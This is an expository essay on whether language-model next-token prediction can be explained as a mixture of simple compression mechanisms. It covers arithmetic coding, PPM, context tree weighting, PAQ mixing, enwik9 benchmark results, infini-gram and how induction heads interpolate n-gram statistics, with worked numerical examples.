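# Can next-token prediction by language models be explained as a mixture of simple compression mechanisms?

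## Prediction, compression and the three versions of the claim

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, based on the preceding tokens, called the context. Tokens are usually words or parts of words. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris", a little on words such as "a" and "the", and almost none on "seventeen". Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict tokens from enormous collections of text, and later training builds on that ability.

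Text compression programs have also predicted text for decades, using simpler methods than large language models. They look for an earlier occurrence of the current phrase, count which words tend to follow which, and average the results. How much of a large model's success comes from similar methods applied at a far greater scale? Calling a model "just autocomplete" implies an answer without specifying what would count as evidence for it. The exact relation between predicting a text and compressing it is a better starting point.

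### Why a predictor is a compressor

During training, a model receives a penalty for each token, called the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, so a token that had probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, a token at 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and a token at 1/1024 has a loss of 10 bits.

These are literal bits, the kind that take up space on a disk. Arithmetic coding turns the model's predictions into those bits, and *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the method step by step. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible next token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the slice for the token that occurred, divides that slice in proportion to the model's next set of probabilities,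 and repeats this until the text ends. The compressed file is the number in the final slice with the shortest binary form.

Take the three-token text "dogs chase cats", and suppose the model gives its tokens probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8 as they come up. Where each slice sits depends on the order in which encoder and decoder agree to list the tokens; one possibility is this:

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits | Interval that remains |
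|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| chase | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| cats | 1/8 | 3 | 0.609375 to 0.625 |

The last interval is 1/64 wide and holds exactly the numbers whose binary digits begin 0.100111. Those six digits identify the text, and six is the sum of the log losses. A model that gave "cats" a higher probability, 1/2, would have needed only four digits. The decompressor runs a second copy of the model, starting with no text. The number falls in the slice for "dogs", so the decompressor writes that token and uses the model to compute the slices for the next one.

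Probabilities are seldom exact powers of 1/2, so some rounding is unavoidable, but a text of any length can be encoded using at most two bits more than its summed log loss. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) use this bound to turn any next-token predictor into a compressor of nearly the same quality.

Converting a compressor into a predictor is less reliable. If adding a token to a text makes the compressed file k bits longer, 2 to the power −k can serve as that token's probability. Delétang and colleagues used the file compressor gzip this way to generate data. But Mazor and colleagues could guarantee a good predictor only from compressors that preserve order, meaning that the compressed files sort in the same order as the originals. The guarantee cannot extend to all compressors if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but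 hard to reverse), as cryptographers widely assume. Some kinds of data would then have an efficient compressor that reaches the theoretical limit, but no efficient next-token predictor that comes close to it.

That result has little bearing on the compressors that matter here. The best of the older text compressors compute explicit probabilities and pass them to an arithmetic coder, as Matt Mahoney, who wrote the first PAQ compressor, explains in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009). Their compressed file sizes and a language model's log loss can therefore be compared directly, in bits.

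### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and mixes in information about the token's position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. It compares the current list with each earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average, which statisticians call kernel smoothing. The second part, a feed-forward network, is a general-purpose function with learned parameters that reworks the list at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the list it received, so later layers receive a running sum of earlier results, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into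 a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Nothing in that description mentions counts or earlier phrases. Training could still produce a network that behaves as if it kept both.

### The candidate devices

The simplest mechanism is matching. The predictor finds an earlier place where the last few tokens were the same and predicts whatever followed there. For example, if a story has introduced "Inspector Villeneuve", then "Villeneuve" is likely to follow the next "Inspector". Transformers contain attention circuits called induction heads that do something close to this.

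Blending deals with a trade-off in which longer contexts are more informative but occur less often. Back-off uses the longest context for which the predictor has counts, while interpolation averages the predictions from contexts of several lengths. After "a pinch of", counts for the whole phrase favour "salt", counts for "of" alone favour "the", and a blend gives some probability to each.

Neither device helps much when no usefully long stretch of the context has occurred before. In that case, a predictor can share statistics between similar contexts. For example, if it has no counts for what follows "the vet bandaged the alpaca's", it can use what followed "the vet bandaged the dog's" and expect "leg".

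The counts can come from the training data (corpus statistics) or from the text the model is currently reading (in-context statistics). "Paris" in the example at the beginning can come only from corpus statistics, while a newly invented detective's surname can come only from in-context statistics. Studies usually examine one kind at a time. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared transformers with rules built from training-data counts and set aside learning from the current text. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) reports comparisons with n-gram models, which predict the next token by counting which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the last few. The counts in that study come only from the text in front of the model. A poor fit in one of these studies would be evidence against only one half of the mixture.

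### Three versions of the claim

The claim that a language model is a mixture of simple predictors can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The output version of the claim is that some mixture of simple predictors gives nearly the same probabilities as the model in each context. Researchers can test this without examining the model's internals, but they must first choose a measure of closeness, such as how often the mixture and the model rank the same token highest or how far apart their full probability distributions are.

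Under the internal version, the model computes its probabilities using such a mixture. Identifiable parts of the network would do the matching, blending and sharing, and disabling one part should remove its contribution and little else.

The construction version is the engineering claim that a system built only from these devices would reach the same log loss on new text.

A close fit to a model's outputs does not establish the internal version of the claim. Earlier work had found that networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 makes 2, solve it by a method resembling the rotation of a clock hand. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that networks of similar structure often use a qualitatively different method, and that the method switches sharply as the network's width and the strength of its attention change. Someone who saw only the correct sums could not tell which method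 had produced them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed the causal tests. These networks are tiny and compute simple functions, but similar ambiguity probably remains in larger ones.

For language, Nguyen compares each of a transformer's predictions with a set of n-gram rules and picks the closest rule. On simple children's stories, the best rule agrees with the model's top token in up to 79% of cases, but the search uses the model's own answer to find that rule. Nguyen separates the form of a prediction (which rule it resembles) from the selection (why that rule and not another), and calls the result a description of the transformer, not an explanation. A mixture that needs the transformer's answer to choose its rule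 also cannot predict anything without the transformer, so this kind of fit gives no direct support to the construction version either.

The internal version also does not imply the construction version. If a network's computation were exactly a mixture, a copy of it would predict equally well, but that copy would just be the trained model. It would not show that someone could build an equally good system from simple devices without first training a large network. Two things could prevent this. First, the devices inside the network may rely on learned settings, above all a measure of which contexts are similar, that nobody knows how to get without such training. Second, accounts of a network's internals are approximate, and log loss penalizes even rare mistakes heavily. Suppose a mixture matches the model exactly on 99 tokens but gives probability 1/2048 to a hundredth token to which the model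 gave 1/2. Its loss on that token is 10 bits higher than the model's, which averages to 0.1 bits per token over all 100 tokens.

Successfully constructing such a mixture would still leave the other versions of the claim open. Two predictors can reach the same average loss while making errors in different places, and they can differ in how useful they are for later tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) describes models with equal loss on their training objective that performed differently on later tasks, with the larger models doing better. It also compares normally trained transformers of various sizes with a lookup table that scored perfectly on the training objective. On one task built from an artificial grammar, the lookup table did worse than all of the transformers. A count-based system that matched a large model's log loss would be remarkable, but it might still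 fail to do much of what the large model does.

### When the claim is empty

All three versions share a weakness: with enough freedom in the mixing, they are true of everything. The proof for the output version takes a few lines. Let the vocabulary have V tokens, and take V predictors, where predictor i always predicts token i with certainty. No predictor could be simpler. In context c, give predictor i the weight

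w_i(c) = p(i | c),

where p(i | c) is the probability that the language model gives to token i. The mixture now assigns token i exactly the probability p(i | c), so it reproduces the model perfectly. It would reproduce a person's guesses or a table of random numbers just as well. All the work has moved into the weights, and nobody has explained anything.

The same problem appears in less artificial settings. *A Universal Approximation Theorem for Mixture of Experts Models* (2016) proves that mixtures whose weights depend on the input can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. *Gated Linear Networks* (2019) reports that gated linear networks, which stack many small units that mix probabilities with weights chosen by context, are universal in the same sense when they are large enough. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017) points out that the mixing networks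 in PAQ-style compressors are special cases of these. So the claim that a big enough context mixer could match a large language model may well be true, but it leaves open how big the mixer must be and how much text it needs, which are the facts in dispute.

The internal version also needs limits. To show that a network runs a given algorithm, researchers look for a map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. They then copy part of the internal state from one input's run into another's and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In its experiments, untrained language models with random weights could not work out who receives something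 in a sentence, yet with sufficiently flexible maps they scored 100% on a test of whether they contained an algorithm for doing so.

In compression contests, Mahoney counts the size of the decompression program as part of the compressed file, because otherwise a contestant could shrink the file to nothing by storing a copy of it inside the program. Explaining a language model as a mixture similarly requires counting the complexity of the rule that combines the predictors. In the strict sense, a mixture combines fixed simple predictors by a rule much simpler than the model being explained. The rule may use how often a context has occurred, how long the current match is, or how well each predictor has done lately, but it may not be a second large network that reads the whole context and decides the answer.

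"Much simpler" has no sharp boundary. A rule with a thousand weights is clearly simple enough to count as an explanation of a model with a hundred billion parameters, and a rule with fifty billion clearly is not. For rules between these sizes, it is sensible to report both how closely the mixture matches the model and how large its rule had to be. Including the model's size can change a compression result completely. Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size with the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, compared with 32.3% for gzip. With the model's parameters included, the Llama 2 total was about fourteen times the size of the original file.

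Of the three devices, sharing between similar contexts is the most likely to hide complexity. Counting and averaging are simple, but "similar" can mean anything from "has the same last word" to "describes the same situation", and a measure that could tell whether two contexts describe the same situation might contain most of what a large model has learned. A short program can also be hard to understand. Knoll and de Freitas (2011), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ*, analysed PAQ8, a compressor whose code anyone can read, and found no intuitive statistical explanation for how some of its modules behave.

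### Who leans which way

The statistician Cosma Shalizi is the most sympathetic to the claim of the writers here, and one of the more careful. In his notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, begun in 2023, he points out that a language model with a fixed maximum context is formally a finite-order Markov model, because its prediction depends on a limited number of preceding tokens. Since most long contexts never recur, the network must be doing "some sort of complicated implicit smoothing across contexts". Shalizi does not think this makes the achievement small, because people have long worked with Markov models of language, including ones with variable context lengths and pooled statistics, and to his knowledge none of them got close to current results.

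Shalizi also proposes an experiment on the construction version. It would give Lempel-Ziv, the dictionary-building method behind gzip, as much memory as a large model has for its parameters, and feed it the same text. He expects its log loss to be comparable, because Lempel-Ziv provably approaches the best possible compression in the long run, though he concedes that even a web-sized collection may be too small to get there. That concession seems crucial, because a guarantee about unlimited data is little evidence of which method learns faster from a limited amount.

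People who build context-mixing compressors tend to be optimistic about how good a predictor can be built this way. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* takes universality as a sign that PAQ-like methods will keep improving as hardware does. That may be right, but universality is also what makes the loose claim empty. Mahoney argues instead that modelling text as well as people do is as hard as artificial intelligence. On that view, matching a large language model would be a major achievement for a compressor, so it would be wrong to describe the model as "just" a compressor.

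Critics of "just pattern matching" object that the phrase describes the problem a model is trained to solve rather than the method it learns. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Kelly, 2026) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs it. Kelly argues that "pattern matching" names the problem training optimizes for and gives almost no information about the resulting algorithm, much as "gravity acting on water" is true of a river but does not explain its course. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) makes the same objection by comparison with evolution, which selected people for reproduction, though not every human thought is about reproducing.

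This is a good objection to the slogan but a weak one to the mixture claim, at least in its internal version, which does name an algorithm. The specific findings that the critics cite are a stronger objection to the mixture claim. Astral Codex Ten describes research by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters so far in the line as positions on helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Keeping a running count of characters and comparing it with a margin is not, on its face, matching, blending or sharing, so a strict mixture would need another way to make the same prediction.

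## Compressors built as explicit mixtures, and how close they come

Programmers have built explicit mixtures for compression since the 1980s, so the construction version of the claim has a long engineering record. These programs start with almost no knowledge of the text and gather counts as they read it. The decompressor gathers the same counts in the same order as it restores the file, so the compressed file doesn't need to include them.

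### Prediction by partial matching

John Cleary and Ian Witten published prediction by partial matching (PPM) in 1984. PPM counts which characters have followed each context, for contexts of every length up to a limit. The limit is typically 5 to 8 bytes (Mahoney 2005, *Adaptive Weighing of Context Models for Lossless Data Compression*), where a byte is one character of ordinary English text. To predict the next character, PPM finds the longest current context that has occurred before. It reserves part of the probability for an "escape", meaning that the next character has never followed this context. After an escape, it drops to a context one character shorter and tries again. If it escapes from every context, it treats all characters as equally likely, so no character ever gets a probability of zero.

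Knoll and de Freitas reproduce the counts for the string "abracadabra" with contexts of up to two letters. The last two letters, "ra", have occurred once before, and "c" followed. In this variant, the escape gets a count equal to the number of different letters seen after the context, so "c" and the escape get 1/2 each. The shorter context "a" has led to "b" twice and to "c" and "d" once each, which leaves the escape with 3/7. The probabilities for the twelfth letter then include these:

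| Next letter | How PPM reaches it | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | found after "ra" | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| b | one escape, then found after "a" | 1/2 × 2/7 | 2.8 |
| r | two escapes, then overall letter counts | 1/2 × 3/7 × 2/16 | 5.2 |
| z | three escapes, then 1 letter in 26 | 1/2 × 3/7 × 5/16 × 1/26 | 8.6 |

This is nearly pure back-off, since each letter gets its probability from the longest context in which it has appeared. The simple version wastes a little probability because "c" keeps a share of the counts after "a", even though coding a "c" would not have required an escape. Better implementations exclude such letters. As Mahoney notes, PPM programs differ mainly in how much probability they set aside for escapes, and the right amount is hard to determine after a single occurrence of "ra".

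### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens introduced in 1995, replaces those rules of thumb with an average that has a performance guarantee. In its basic form, it predicts one bit at a time. A context tree is a rule for how far to look back. For example, it might use only the previous bit if that bit was a 1, but the previous three bits if it was a 0. There are 2 such trees of depth at most one, 26 of depth at most three and 458,330 of depth at most five. The algorithm averages the predictions of all the trees up to a chosen depth, using a recursion that takes little computation.

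Suppose that a zeros and b ones have followed context s so far. A predictor that looks no further back gives the next bit a probability of (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1) of being a one. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to all the bits that actually followed s gives P_e(s). The weighted probability is then

P_w(s) = ½ P_e(s) + ½ P_w(0s) P_w(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the context s extended one bit further into the past. At the maximum depth, P_w(s) is simply P_e(s). The first term bets that s is already long enough, and the second bets that one more bit of history will help. For the empty context, P_w is the probability of the whole text so far. To predict the next bit, the program works out how much each possible value would shrink that number.

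When the maximum depth is one and the text is 0101, preceded by a 1, counting bits without regard to the previous bit gives the text probability P_e = 3/128. Splitting on the previous bit gives a much higher probability, because a 0 has always followed a 1 and a 1 has always followed a 0. The two contexts contribute 3/8 each, which multiply to 9/64. The average of the split and unsplit probabilities is 21/256, and six sevenths of it comes from the split. The unsplit predictor assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being 0, and the split predictor assigns 5/6, so the mixture assigns 1/7 × 1/2 + 6/7 × 5/6, or about 0.79.

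The guarantee holds because the average includes every tree with a fixed starting weight. The compressed text can therefore exceed what the best tree would have needed by at most minus the logarithm of that tree's starting weight. In the example this is one bit, however long the text is. Context tree weighting is a very clean example of a mixture in the strict sense, and researchers have constructed transformers that carry it out. But the guarantee covers only the trees, and no context tree can use the resemblance between "the vet bandaged" and "the doctor bandaged", because the two phrases differ a few characters back.

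### PAQ and mixing on the log-odds scale

Mahoney's PAQ programs gave up the guarantee in order to use more kinds of context. In PPM, a context is an unbroken run of the most recent characters. In PAQ, it can be any function of the preceding data, such as the last whole word ignoring capitalization, the byte directly above in a table, or the last few bytes with one skipped. Ignoring capitalization and skipping bytes are crude ways to share statistics between similar contexts.

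The first version, PAQ1, had 13 predictors. Eight used the last 0 to 7 bytes, two used words, and two handled tables and images. The thirteenth was a match model, which finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last eight or more bytes and predicts the bit that followed it. Most of the predictors favour recent evidence. If ten zeros and then five ones have followed a context, plain counting gives a probability of 1/3 that the next bit is a one. PAQ discards part of the older evidence whenever a new bit contradicts it, so it ends with counts of 2 zeros and 5 ones, which give a probability of 5/7.

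PAQ1 combined its predictors with fixed weights that Mahoney had tuned by hand. PAQ4 began adjusting the weights after every bit, and since PAQ7 the programs have mixed on the log-odds scale:

p = squash(Σ wᵢ stretch(pᵢ)),

where stretch(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and squash(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) undoes it. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0 on this scale, while probabilities close to 0 or 1 lie far out on either side.

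Suppose three predictors give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 that the next bit is a one, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their stretched values, or log-odds, are 2.197, 0.405 and 0. The weighted sum is 1.220, which squashes to a probability of about 0.77. A weighted average of the original probabilities gives 0.73, because the third predictor's 0.5 pulls the result towards the middle. On the log-odds scale, a prediction of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, and predictions near 0 or 1 have a large effect.

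After the bit arrives, each weight changes according to

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η stretch(pᵢ)(y − p),

where y is the bit and η is the learning rate. If the bit is a one, the error y − p is 0.228. With η at 0.1 (real programs use something closer to 0.001), the weights become 0.550, 0.309 and 0.200, and the same three predictions would now combine to 0.79. If the bit had been a zero, the first predictor's weight would have dropped to 0.330 as the price of its confidence. The rule is one step of gradient descent on the log loss, so the mixer is reducing the same quantity that a language model's training reduces. Working in bits does not spoil the comparison either, since multiplying the probabilities of a token's bits gives the probability of the token.

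PAQ also keeps several sets of weights and uses a small context to select among them. PAQ4 had eight sets and used three bits of the previous byte to pick one. The choice of weights therefore depends on the text, but on so little of it that PAQ is still well within the strict sense of a mixture.

On the Calgary corpus, an old collection of 14 test files, Knoll and de Freitas report an average of 2.04 bits per character for one of the best PPM programs and 1.73 for PAQ8. Much of that gain comes from files that are not prose. PAQ8 halved the compressed size of a scanned page, from 0.70 to 0.35 bits per character, but for Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd* the reduction was only from 2.14 to 2.01. For ordinary English, PPM seems to capture most of the benefit already by blending contexts of different lengths.

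### Results on a gigabyte of Wikipedia

The best public comparison comes from Mahoney, in *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last updated in March 2026. It ranks programs on the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, a file known as enwik9. The score includes the zipped decompressor. A few of the entries, with the totals converted to bits per byte:

| Program | Method | Total, millions of bytes | Bits per byte |
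|---|---|---|---|
| nncp 3.2 | transformer | 107.3 | 0.858 |
| cmix 21 | context mixing with an LSTM | 108.2 | 0.866 |
| jax-compress | LSTM | 113.4 | 0.907 |
| cmix 11 (2016) | context mixing without an LSTM | 123.2 | 0.985 |
| paq8px 206 | context mixing with an LSTM | 125.1 | 1.001 |
| durilca'kingsize | PPM | 127.8 | 1.022 |
| CTW 0.1 | context tree weighting | 212.0 | 1.696 |
| gzip 1.3.5 | Lempel-Ziv | 322.6 | 2.581 |

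An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. Nncp, by the programmer Fabrice Bellard, is an ordinary transformer in most respects; version 3 had 199 million parameters. Its decompressor takes up only 0.6 million bytes because it doesn't contain the trained parameters. The network trains on the text while compressing it, and the decompressor repeats the training. All these programs therefore learn from the same gigabyte, apart from any dictionary they include, which makes the table a much fairer test than most comparisons between language models and compressors.

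Simple methods compress the file very well. PPM removes 87% of it, and the transformer removes 89%. The PPM program took about 23 minutes, while cmix 11, on a different machine, took more than four days to produce a total 3.6% smaller than PPM's. Context tree weighting does poorly by comparison, though the program tested was an early one that used only 144 megabytes of memory, against 13 gigabytes for the PPM entry. Context tree weighting is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best context tree, but this guarantee is worth less when other programs have better predictors to mix.

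Percentages of the original file size, however, make the weaker programs look better than they are. The gap between cmix 11 and nncp is 0.127 bits per byte, which adds up to almost 13 bits over a 100-byte sentence. On average, nncp therefore gives such a sentence about 6,700 times the probability that cmix 11 does.

### Which of the mixtures contain a neural network

The current cmix trails nncp, a transformer, by only 0.9%, but this doesn't show that a mixture of simple mechanisms can nearly match a transformer, because cmix is no longer such a mixture. Knoll's *CMIX* describes version 20 as an ensemble of 2,090 models, most of them from other open-source compressors. It also contains an LSTM, a deep network trained by backpropagation, which predicts whole bytes and takes the predictions of a PPM model among its inputs. The paq8px result in the table also comes from a run with an optional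 LSTM switched on.

cmix's mixer is a small neural network, but it arguably still counts as a simple rule. It stacks PAQ's mixer into three layers of weights. Each unit tries to predict the next bit directly, no error signal passes between layers, and hand-written rules decide which units are active. The LSTM does not count as a simple rule, because it can learn features of the text that nobody specified. In *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks*, Bellard (2019) made a similar distinction between the leading compressors, which used neural networks mostly to mix statistics from hand-coded models, and his own, which had no hand-coded models to mix.

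cmix added its LSTM in version 12, in November 2016, and that release cut the total by only 1%. The total fell another 11% by version 21, but much else changed in between. For example, version 19 copied a rival program by reordering the Wikipedia articles so that related ones sit next to each other, and that release cut the total by 3.6%. The obvious way to isolate the LSTM's contribution is to run the current cmix with it turned off. Without that experiment, the best guide to what the simple mechanisms achieve on their own is cmix 11, which is ten years old.

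The benchmark also lists results for the first tenth of the file. There, cmix 21 beats nncp by 2%, but nncp comes out ahead on the full file. The trend is clearer for cmix 11, which has no LSTM. Its compressed file is 4% larger than nncp's on the smaller file and 15% larger on the full one. Two sizes are too few to establish a scaling law, cmix 11 and nncp are seven years apart, and cmix's tables may have run short of memory. Still, these results count against the construction version of the claim, because the transformer seems to gain more from additional text and large language models train on thousands of times more text than this.

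These compressors may also be tuned to the test file. The Hutter Prize pays for improvements on enwik9 under limits of 10 gigabytes of memory and roughly 50 hours, and its rules permit programs that work on no other file. *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists fx2-cmix, a slimmed-down relative of cmix, at the top of its record table with 110.8 million bytes. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries are heavily overfitted to enwik9, though PAQ8 appears not to be. Newer entries also rely more on neural networks. For example, *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission, enlarges the LSTM and adds a small pretrained correction network with 23,002 bytes of weights.

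### Language models brought in from outside

In the paper that made this comparison famous, by Delétang and colleagues, the large models had instead finished training before they compressed the file. The largest, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and compressed enwik9 to 8.3% of its size. Counting those parameters at two bytes each brought the total to 140 times the size of the original file.

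For text, the only general-purpose compressors compared with Chinchilla were gzip and LZMA2, and the better of the two reduced the file to 23.0% of its original size. By 2021, cmix, one of the best mixtures, had compressed the same file to 11.2%, with its decompressor included, and it now reaches 10.8%. Chinchilla's compressed output is smaller than the better general-purpose compressor's by a factor of almost three, but only about a quarter smaller than cmix's.

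Even that figure is hard to interpret, because Chinchilla and cmix were tested under different conditions. Chinchilla's context was reset every 2,048 bytes, so it could not use an article's beginning to predict its end. The same restriction increased gzip's output by half, to 48.1% of the original size. cmix could use all the text it had already processed, up to a billion bytes. But Chinchilla had already been trained on a vast collection that included Wikipedia, which may well have contained many of these articles or later versions of them.

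More recent work has reduced how much the model adds to the total compressed size. Tsai (2026) reports compressing enwik9 to about 18% of its original size, counting the language model and with no extra training, and calls this the state of the art. That may be true among pretrained language models, but cmix and nncp compress far better when their size is counted in a similar way.

Whether to count a language model's parameters toward the compressed size depends on the question. A contest to shrink one file has to count them. A test of whether a mixture could stand in for the model should probably not count all of them against a single gigabyte, since the same parameters serve for any text. But then the mixture should get the same training beforehand. Cmix learned English from the file it was compressing, and such programs do better with more text. Knoll's figures work out at 1.82 bits per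 character on *Far from the Madding Crowd*, which is less than a megabyte, and 1.42 on ten megabytes of Dickens. The books differ, but a good part of that drop is probably due to the extra text.

### Counting over trillions of tokens

One count-based model, *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), was trained on about as much text as a large language model. It indexes 5 trillion tokens and puts no limit on context length.

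Infini-gram counts phrases using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding the first and last and subtracting their places in the list. This takes about 20 milliseconds for a phrase of any length, and the index needs 7 bytes per token. An ordinary table of counts would be too large, since five-token sequences alone would fill 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

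To predict a token, the model finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in the corpus and uses the proportions of the tokens that followed it as its probabilities. If the last 15 tokens occur once and the last 16 never do, the token that followed that one occurrence gets probability 1. This is only matching with back-off, so the model ignores counts from shorter contexts and from contexts that are similar but not identical.

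In a test on human-written documents, with an index of 360 billion tokens, this model predicted 47% of tokens correctly. A conventional five-token model using the same data got 29%. Liu and colleagues had first removed training documents that overlapped too much with the test set, so that the model couldn't copy the answers. Accuracy passed 75% where the match was at least 15 tokens long. The model was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next.

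An accuracy of 47% is impressive for such a crude method, and a better mixture could only improve on it, but compression depends on log loss. In more than half of the cases, only one continuation appeared in the corpus, so the model gave it probability 1, and about a quarter of those predictions were wrong. The true token then had probability zero and would take infinitely many bits to encode, so infini-gram cannot compress a text by itself. PPM uses escapes to avoid this problem.

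Liu and colleagues got around the problem by taking a weighted average of infini-gram's probabilities and a neural model's, with one weight for cases with a single continuation and another for the rest. Adding counts from 1.8 trillion tokens lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average log loss in bits per token, from 4.65 to 3.95. That reduced its loss by 0.24 bits per token, or about a tenth. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 73%" comes from a smaller model, trained only on public-domain text, predicting emails from the energy company Enron. The percentage is the share of the gap between that model's perplexity and 1 that the counts closed.

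The result for GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, bears more directly on the mixture claim. GPT-J was trained on the same collection that supplied the counts, yet combining its predictions with those from the counts still lowered its perplexity from 6.51 to 5.85. A network that already contained an accurate copy of this lookup would have gained almost nothing. The two kinds of model also make different errors. On the tokens that Llama 2 predicted worst, infini-gram was still right more than 20% of the time. Large models therefore lack some of the information in the counts, so they are not just the count model with something added. Their much lower overall loss must come partly from other mechanisms.

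The combined model had lower perplexity but did not write better text. In preliminary experiments, it sometimes produced an irrelevant token and then went off topic, and Liu and colleagues warn against using it in place of a neural model to generate text.

Most follow-up work has treated infini-gram as a tool. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) shrinks the index to 44% of the corpus's size, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses infini-gram to estimate n-gram probabilities, which it compares with language models. *The COUNT* (2026) moves the counts inside the neural model instead of averaging the n-gram and neural outputs at the end.

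Nobody seems to have run a full context mixer on a corpus of this size. Infini-gram used that much data without blending predictions, and cmix, which does blend them, has been trained on only a gigabyte. The large Lempel-Ziv experiment that Shalizi proposes would provide the data and memory, but Lempel-Ziv is a weaker predictor than PPM or PAQ.

The nearest thing to an attempt is gmix, which Knoll presents in *gmix* as an effort to build a large language model from compression techniques. It uses a gated linear network to combine an ensemble of predictors and runs on a single processor thread. It leaves out the built-in knowledge that helps cmix, such as the fact that spaces usually separate words. It can also stop learning while it generates text, whereas cmix keeps learning from its own output and soon falls into repetitive loops. The first version of gmix, from November 2024, compressed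 enwik9 to 122.5 million bytes, about 13% more than cmix 21. Knoll describes the project as early in development, with no models trained on large amounts of text ready to share.

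## Theory: how attention can match and blend contexts

PPM and PAQ keep their counts in tables. A transformer has no such tables, but at every token it can recompute the same proportions from the text in its context. Theorists prove this by choosing a network's weights by hand and showing that the network then computes a particular count-based predictor. Most of the proofs concern Markov chains of order k, which are artificial sources where the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols. All the counts in these proofs are in-context statistics.

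### The two-layer induction circuit

Each transformer layer runs several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned way of comparing positions. The induction circuit uses heads in two layers.

Suppose a story has mentioned "Inspector Villeneuve" once and has just reached "Inspector" again. The position holding "Villeneuve" is useful for predicting the next token. At first, the list of numbers there records only that token and its place in the text, so a search for "Inspector" would miss it. A first-layer head always attends to the previous position, whatever the tokens are, and copies the token there into an unused part of the current position's list. The list at "Villeneuve" then also records that "Inspector" came just before, so the search can find it.

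A second-layer head then compares the current token, "Inspector", with the copied predecessor at every earlier position. The position of "Villeneuve" scores highly because its predecessor matches, and the head retrieves "Villeneuve" as the continuation. If several names have followed "Inspector", the head averages them. For example, if "Villeneuve" has followed it twice and "Marsh" once, they get weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

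For a context of k tokens, k first-layer heads copy the tokens from one place back, two places back and so on. The second-layer head then raises a position's score for each copied token that matches the current context.

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, proved that a one-layer network can compute order-3 proportions accurately only if its number of heads plus the length of its embeddings grows almost as fast as the length of the text. A single layer would therefore have to be unreasonably large to handle long texts.

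### The predictor this circuit computes

Earlier analyses mostly assumed that the second-layer head attends only to exact matches. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what the circuit computes without that assumption. Attention turns scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Before the division, position s has the weight

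w_s = exp(β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β_k a_k),

where a_r is 1 if the token r places before s is the same as the r-th token from the end of the current text, and 0 otherwise. The parameters β₁ to β_k set how much each agreement counts. The probability of token m is then

p(m) = (total weight of positions that hold m) / (total weight of all positions).

Suppose the text is A B A C A B A and k = 1. The current token is the final A, so a position matches if the token just before it is A. A matching position has weight e^β, set to 4 here, and a position that doesn't match has weight e⁰ = 1. The first position is excluded because it has no predecessor.

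| Position | Token there | Token before it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | A | 4 |
| 3 | A | B | 1 |
| 4 | C | A | 4 |
| 5 | A | C | 1 |
| 6 | B | A | 4 |
| 7 | A | B | 1 |

The weights add up to 15, of which B has 8, C has 4 and A has 3. The next-token probabilities are therefore 8/15, 4/15 and 3/15.

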